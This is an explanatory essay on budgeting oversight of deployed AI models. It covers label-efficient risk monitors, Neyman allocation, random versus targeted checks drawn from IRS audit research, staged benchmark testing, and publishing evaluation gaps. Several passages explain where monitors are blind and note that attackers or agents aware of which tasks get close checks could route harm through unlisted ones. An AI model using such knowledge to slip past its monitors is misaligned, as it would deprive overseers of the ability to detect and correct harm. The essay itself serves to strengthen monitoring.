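Monitoring a model in use keeps requiring new expert labels, because the users and their requests change. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites work that identifies the shortage of labels as the main open problem in monitoring medical AI. Without labels, programs can detect that something may have changed, but they can't measure how much worse the model has become. The paper's own method divides one budget between cheap predictions and expert labels to estimate an average or a rate.

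Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a corrected judge as an alarm system. At each time step, the monitor receives one true label, plus 15 labels from a cheap model. It uses the correction formula to estimate the error rate at that step, then averages the estimates over all steps so far. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on that average exceeds the upper bound on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

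In one test, a small language model answered questions, and from step 200 the researchers added harder ones that a larger model had got wrong. The true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and a monitor that used only the true labels at about step 530, so the judge reduced the delay from about 250 steps to 220. In a test with increasingly distorted images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the same two monitors raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, respectively. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm in that test.

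Better judges helped more. With the version that adjusts the judge's weight over time, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, which was still 170 steps after the true rate passed the limit.

The mathematical guarantee covers only false alarms. Zhang, Cai and colleagues set the chance of ever raising one to at most 25%. They don't guarantee that the monitor will detect a real problem within any given time, and averaging over the whole history makes it slower after a long good period. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the error rate suddenly rises by 20. The true average passes the tolerance within about 67 steps if the rise follows 200 good steps, but takes 3,000 if it follows 9,000. The method is suited to lasting, widespread deterioration, which it was designed to detect.

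### An accurate average can hide a rare failure

Suppose the judge always misses a kind of harm that occurs in one output in 10,000, or 100 times in a million outputs. A random sample of 400 includes none of these cases about 96% of the time, and the corrected estimate is then the same as if this kind of harm didn't exist. When the sample does include one, full correction raises the estimate by 0.25 points, which is 25 times the true share. That is still much smaller than the standard error, so the company would learn of the problem only if someone read the expert's verdict on that output and recognised the harm as something new. If the experts also overlook this kind of harm, the sample can't reveal it even when it includes a case.

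*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies ways to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too small to measure by ordinary sampling at a reasonable cost. These methods estimate how likely a model is to produce a specific output, so a tester must know which output to look for.

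## How should a fixed oversight budget be divided?

A company that can afford a fixed number of expert reviews has to decide which outputs the experts will read. The standard rule from survey statistics gives the most precise overall estimate for the money if the company knows how much the outputs in each category vary. If the company is wrong about that, following the rule can lead it to assign every review to categories where a cheap check already finds problems, and none to the check's blind spots.

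### Neyman allocation

Suppose the company sorts outputs into categories, such as flagged and unflagged. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, sets the number of reviews for each category. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, ranks it among the most widely used methods in sampling. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata*, describes the version that allows for different costs:

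nₕ ∝ NₕSₕ / √cₕ

where nₕ is the number of reviews in category h, Nₕ the number of outputs in it, Sₕ the standard deviation of the experts' verdicts, and cₕ the cost of one review. If a share p of the category is harmful, Sₕ is √(p(1 − p)).

The rule comes from comparing what one more dollar achieves in each category. The variance of the overall estimate depends on the sum of Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ. One more review in category h lowers that sum by about Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ², so one more dollar lowers it by about Nₕ²Sₕ²/(cₕnₕ²). If a dollar lowered the sum more in one category than in another, the company could get a better estimate for the same price by moving money there. So at the best split, one more dollar lowers the sum by the same amount in every category, and solving for nₕ gives the rule. A category whose reviews cost four times as much gets half as many reviews as an otherwise identical category.

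In the earlier example of a million outputs, the screen flagged 10,000, of which 600 were harmful, and missed 400 harmful ones among the other 990,000. If all reviews cost the same, the rule puts about 890 of 1,000 reviews on unflagged outputs and 110 on flagged ones. Unflagged outputs get most of the reviews because there are 99 times as many of them, even though they vary much less.

### A category that looks clean

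The company has to guess those figures. If it believes no unflagged outputs are harmful, its estimate of Sₕ for them is zero, and the rule assigns all 1,000 reviews to flagged outputs. Nobody then reads the unflagged outputs, so the company can't discover whether it is wrong.

Software can automate the same mistake. The library in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a form of Neyman allocation that uses the standard deviation of a cheap judge's verdicts in place of the experts'. If the judge can't recognise some kind of harm and rates every output in a category as safe, the formula gives that category no expert labels unless someone sets a minimum.

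Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much an overconfident judge can increase error. They used 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. Each answer had an automatic score and a human verdict on whether the cited evidence supported it. They sorted the answers into ten groups by score and compared two ways of choosing 250 for human labelling. Proportional sampling takes the same fraction of every group, while Neyman's rule takes more from groups where the scores suggest that human verdicts will vary. Compared with proportional sampling, Neyman's rule lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and raised it for the other six, by up to 71.7%.

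In the worst case, nearly all the scores in the top group were close to 1, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5. People had accepted only 77% of the answers in that group. When the researchers made the judges' probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 comparisons across all their datasets. They recommend starting with proportional sampling, which still benefits from the judges' scores. On their preference datasets, sampling without score groups had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling.

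Learning the variation from early expert labels can also fail. If 2% of a category is harmful, the first five reviews find nothing harmful 90% of the time, and the estimated variation is then zero. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) tested a program for estimating how often a classifier of online comments made mistakes. The program always placed the next label where it expected the largest gain, based on the labels so far. Its mean squared error was 1.8 times that of an ideal split with 100 labels, and 33.6 times with 2,000. The ideal split's error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the program's own error barely fell with 20 times as many.

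An equal split between the five groups of comments was never more than 21% worse than the ideal. Morikawa and colleagues' method, which keeps sampling groups whose variation is still uncertain, stayed within about 8% of the ideal. They also recommend a minimum quota for every group, because a rule that minimises the error of a single average may neglect groups that matter for safety.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a minimum into its formula for dividing labels among groups of questions. The method estimates each group's variation from a smaller model's answers, then adds 0.75 to every estimate. The original estimates can't exceed 0.5, so a group that looks completely certain still gets at least 60% as many labels per question as the most uncertain group. Even so, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average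 than a plain random sample to reach the same precision.

The variance added by such a minimum has a simple upper bound. Suppose the company reserves a share f of its reviews for a random sample of all outputs and divides the rest by Neyman's rule. Every category then gets at least 1 − f of its Neyman quota, so if the company's beliefs are right, the variance is at most 1/(1 − f) times the lowest possible. With f = 0.2, the variance is up to 25% higher and the standard error up to 12% higher.

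Every category also gets at least f times as many reviews as it would in a plain random sample of the same total size. The variance is therefore at most 1/f (here, five) times that of the plain sample, even if the company's beliefs are badly wrong. Without the reserve, the estimate could leave out whole categories. The reserve also gives every output some chance of being reviewed, which the correction formula for a cheap judge requires.

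Precision may not be the right goal. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can give few labels to the prompts that matter most for a decision about a model update.

### How to spend 1,000 expert reviews

Suppose 30% of the outputs a screen flags are harmful, and 0.5% of the outputs it doesn't flag are failures of one kind that it can't detect. If experts read m random unflagged outputs, the chance that they find at least one such failure is 1 − 0.995ᵐ.

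| Random reviews of unflagged outputs | Reviews of flagged outputs | Chance of finding the unrecognised failure | Harmful cases confirmed among flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 300 |
| 100 | 900 | 39% | 270 |
| 200 | 800 | 63% | 240 |
| 600 | 400 | 95% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 99% | 0 |

If the company moves 200 reviews to unflagged outputs, its experts will confirm about 60 fewer harmful cases, though the loss is smaller if they skip the flags with the lowest scores. They will also find, on average, one case of the unrecognised failure. The experts find fewer cases in total, but that one case may be enough for engineers to improve the screen, and a million unflagged outputs would contain 5,000 cases like it.

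The company can work out how many reviews to move by asking how many confirmed cases the discovery is worth. If the answer is V, one more random review after m others pays for itself as long as

0.005 × 0.995ᵐ × V > 0.3

Moving 200 reviews is justified if V is at least about 160, and moving 600 if V is at least about 1,200. These thresholds assume that the failure exists. If the company thinks the chance of that is only one in ten, the thresholds rise to about 1,600 and 12,000. A discovery that would prevent 5,000 equally harmful cases would then still justify moving 200 reviews, but not 600.

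Rarer failures take longer to find. If a failure makes up 0.05% of unflagged outputs, 200 reviews have about a 10% chance of finding it. A company that reviews a new 200 every month has about a 70% chance of finding it within a year. Both figures assume that the experts recognise the failure when they read it. A second cheap monitor is a poor substitute for these reviews, because even monitors from different developers often miss the same cases.

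### Concentrated or random checks

Concentrating money on the riskiest tasks can make expensive safeguards affordable. If a set of safeguards makes a task 100 times as expensive, applying it to every task would cost too much, but applying it to one task in 1,000 raises the total cost by only about 10%. Some risky tasks are easy to identify, such as changing a company's main database or training the next model. A company can also restrict dangerous permissions to a few agents and watch those agents closely. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, a 2025 paper, studies how to combine several monitors on a limited budget.

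Concentrating oversight on risky tasks works only as well as the company's list of those tasks. If an agent can do serious harm through a task the company considers routine, that task gets the cheap check every time. Attackers who learn what is on the list can use tasks that aren't on it. Checks of the listed tasks also don't measure how common harm is in other tasks.

Random checks avoid these problems, but when harm is rare, most checks find nothing. They are also intrusive, since people may have to read private conversations that gave no cause for suspicion. And they can't replace safeguards on the most dangerous tasks, where a single failure may be a disaster.

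Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, derives a compromise for airport security. Guards search for one wrongdoer by picking people at random and may pick the same person twice. If each pick has a probability qⱼ of landing on person j, finding that person takes 1/qⱼ picks on average. Averaged over everyone who might be the wrongdoer, the expected number is

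Σ pⱼ / qⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that person j is the wrongdoer. If the guards pick people in proportion to risk, qⱼ equals pⱼ and every term is 1. The total is then the number of people, the same as if the guards ignored risk altogether, because they waste so many picks on the same high-risk people. The sum is smallest when qⱼ is proportional to the square root of pⱼ. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of a traveller who is nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist and should get three times as many checks.

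Suppose a company has 1,000 user accounts, 100 of them nine times as risky as the rest. Finding one culprit takes an average of 1,000 checks if accounts are picked at random or in proportion to risk, and 800 under the square-root rule. But if the company records which accounts it has checked and works down from the riskiest, it needs only about 300. The square-root rule is best only when a company can't keep such a record. It comes closer to the best possible method when a check can miss the culprit, because then even a company that keeps a record has to recheck accounts. As Scientific American points out, the rule also needs accurate estimates of risk, which are hard to get. Like Neyman's rule, it gives no checks to accounts with an estimated risk of zero.

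### Evidence from tax audits

Tax agencies have faced this choice for decades. *Are risk based tax audit strategies rewarded* (Eberhartinger, Safaei and colleagues) cites a 2017 survey in which half of 53 tax administrations used predictive models to choose whom to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims most audits at returns that look suspicious, but it also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, drawn separately from different groups of taxpayers, to estimate how much tax people fail to report.

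Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing whom to audit. They knew the result of every audit, so they could replay each year with a budget of 600 audits and see what each method would have found. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate of unreported tax was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates.

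| How the audits were chosen | Unreported tax found | Audits that found almost nothing | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| A tenth at random, the rest by highest predicted amount | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, with higher odds for riskier returns | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

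Targeted audits found more than three times as much tax as random audits. Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error, and cut the bias by more than half. The typical error, calculated from the squared bias plus the squared spread, was about 10% for this mix, compared with 15% for all-random audits and 19% for pure targeting.

Henderson and colleagues still prefer the method in the last row, because the mix's remaining bias isn't guaranteed to be small. Their preferred method gives every return a known chance of an audit and weights the results accordingly, so it is unbiased in theory, but its estimates vary widely. For all the targeted methods, the first two years of audits in each replay were random and supplied the data for the predictions.

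Random audits also revealed a problem with the IRS's choice of target that the targeted audits alone couldn't have shown. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined records of 780,000 audits with nearly 72,000 random ones. It estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. An important reason was that the main programme for auditing people who claim a tax credit for low earners looked for excessive claims of such credits and gave too little priority to claimants who hid business income, who often owed more. Simulations based on the random audits showed that aiming at total unpaid tax would find more of it, at a higher cost per audit, and would select fewer Black taxpayers.

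Cheap audits tend to be narrow. Mail audits usually cover only a few issues, according to Elzayn and colleagues. Audits cost an average of $564 by mail and $6,418 in person, according to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025). The IRS handled about 85% of its audits by mail in 2023.

Even a thorough random audit can miss things. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the IRS adjusts its results for unpaid tax that its own examiners overlook, which raises the estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO found that the IRS hadn't investigated why its examiners miss so much. An AI company that relies on random expert reviews has the same weakness if its experts overlook some kinds of harm.

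The tax evidence supports mixing targeted and random checks, but it doesn't show that a tenth is the right random share for AI systems. The IRS can recover some money from almost any mistake, whereas an AI company may care most about a few rare and severe failures. The company would need a larger random sample to find them, along with full protection for the tasks it already knows are dangerous.

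### Coarse tests first

Testers can also divide a budget into stages, running a small test on every model and then spending the rest on further tests of the models that did best. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes Flash-HELM, which does this with HELM, a large set of language-model tests from Stanford. Flash-HELM's designers found that they could cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. The article reports no general way to reduce computation for benchmarks that train a new model as part of the test.

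Suppose a tester has 20 models and a benchmark of 10,000 questions. Asking every model 100 questions and then testing the best four in full takes 42,000 answers instead of 200,000. Some good models will miss the second stage through bad luck, though a longer first stage would make this less common. But a model whose special strength doesn't show up in the first stage will be dropped every time. This matters little to someone looking for the best general assistant, but a safety tester may care most about such a model.

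Ling and colleagues point out other limits in their survey. When models have similar scores, staged testing may need almost the whole benchmark, and some methods identify the winner without fully scoring the rest. Checking results after each stage also requires a stopping rule designed for repeated looks, since otherwise a tester may stop when one model is ahead by chance. A safety team could also send a random selection of the low-scoring models to the second stage, for the same reason that experts should read some unflagged outputs.

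### A few long runs and new questions

One run of 50 million tokens can use as much of the budget as twenty runs of 2.5 million, so few testers can afford long runs on every task. They can instead randomly sample the tasks that a model failed at a lower token limit and give those a much higher one. Concentrating the budget on failed tasks does no harm here, because a task the model has already solved counts as solved at every higher limit on a success curve.

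Suppose a model fails half of a set of tasks at 10 million tokens and, as on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, solves another 8% of the set at 50 million. The larger budget then turns 16% of its failures into successes. Rerunning ten of the failed tasks at 50 million tokens would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. It wouldn't measure the gain precisely, because one success in ten is compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a rise of about 22 points in the overall score.

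Changing the questions costs little if a benchmark is large and the tester uses only part of it. A tester who draws a new set of 50 questions for each of five models has a 92% chance of including at least one question on a topic that makes up 1% of the benchmark, compared with 39% for a tester who reuses the same set. New sets make scores harder to compare, so keeping half of the questions fixed and changing the rest is a reasonable compromise.

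Changing which questions are used from a benchmark can't reveal a kind of failure that none of its questions cover. Developers may also tune their systems to public questions, and secret questions help only if they differ enough from the public ones. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a review in which 12 of 17 agent benchmarks had either no secret tasks or the wrong kind.

### Sharing logs and publishing omissions

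Developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for nearly the same tests. The EvalEval Coalition, which published that article, wants them to share the records of each run in a common format. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. The article includes no calculation to support this estimate, and its own figures make it doubtful for agent benchmarks, where choosing fewer tasks already cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Sharing may well be the best option for tests that require training new models. For example, testing one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 960 hours on an advanced chip and costs about $2,400.

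With sharing, nobody has to drop a question or shorten a run, and other people can look for problems that the scores don't reveal. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed one agent set-up after its logs showed that the set-up had access to leaked test data. But if five organisations rely on the same faulty run, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single report. Public logs can also give away test questions, so testers may need to delay publication or share some logs only with trusted auditors.

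Publishing what a check left out costs a tester almost nothing. A useful statement would list the untested languages, tasks and kinds of harm, the limits on tokens and attempts, and the number of expert reviews in each category. It would also list the outputs that had no chance of being reviewed. Many published results omit even the token limit. Morikawa and colleagues recommend reporting how many labels each group received, and Ling and colleagues want complete logs whenever a tester uses earlier results to choose what to run next.

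An outside reviewer can get an agency to document where an AI system is unsuitable, as happened at the IRS. The IRS has been trying out an AI system that helps choose its research audits, and GAO found that important parts of the system were undocumented. By August 2025 the IRS had written a memo naming the kinds of tax return for which the system is unsuitable, but it had paused work on a process for validating the system, citing other priorities.

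Full disclosure can help people evade checks. The IRS keeps the details of its targeting secret so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to escape an audit. An AI company has the same reason not to publish an exact list of what its monitor misses. It could instead give that list to independent auditors and tell the public which broad areas it hasn't tested, so that nobody mistakes a missing test for a good result.
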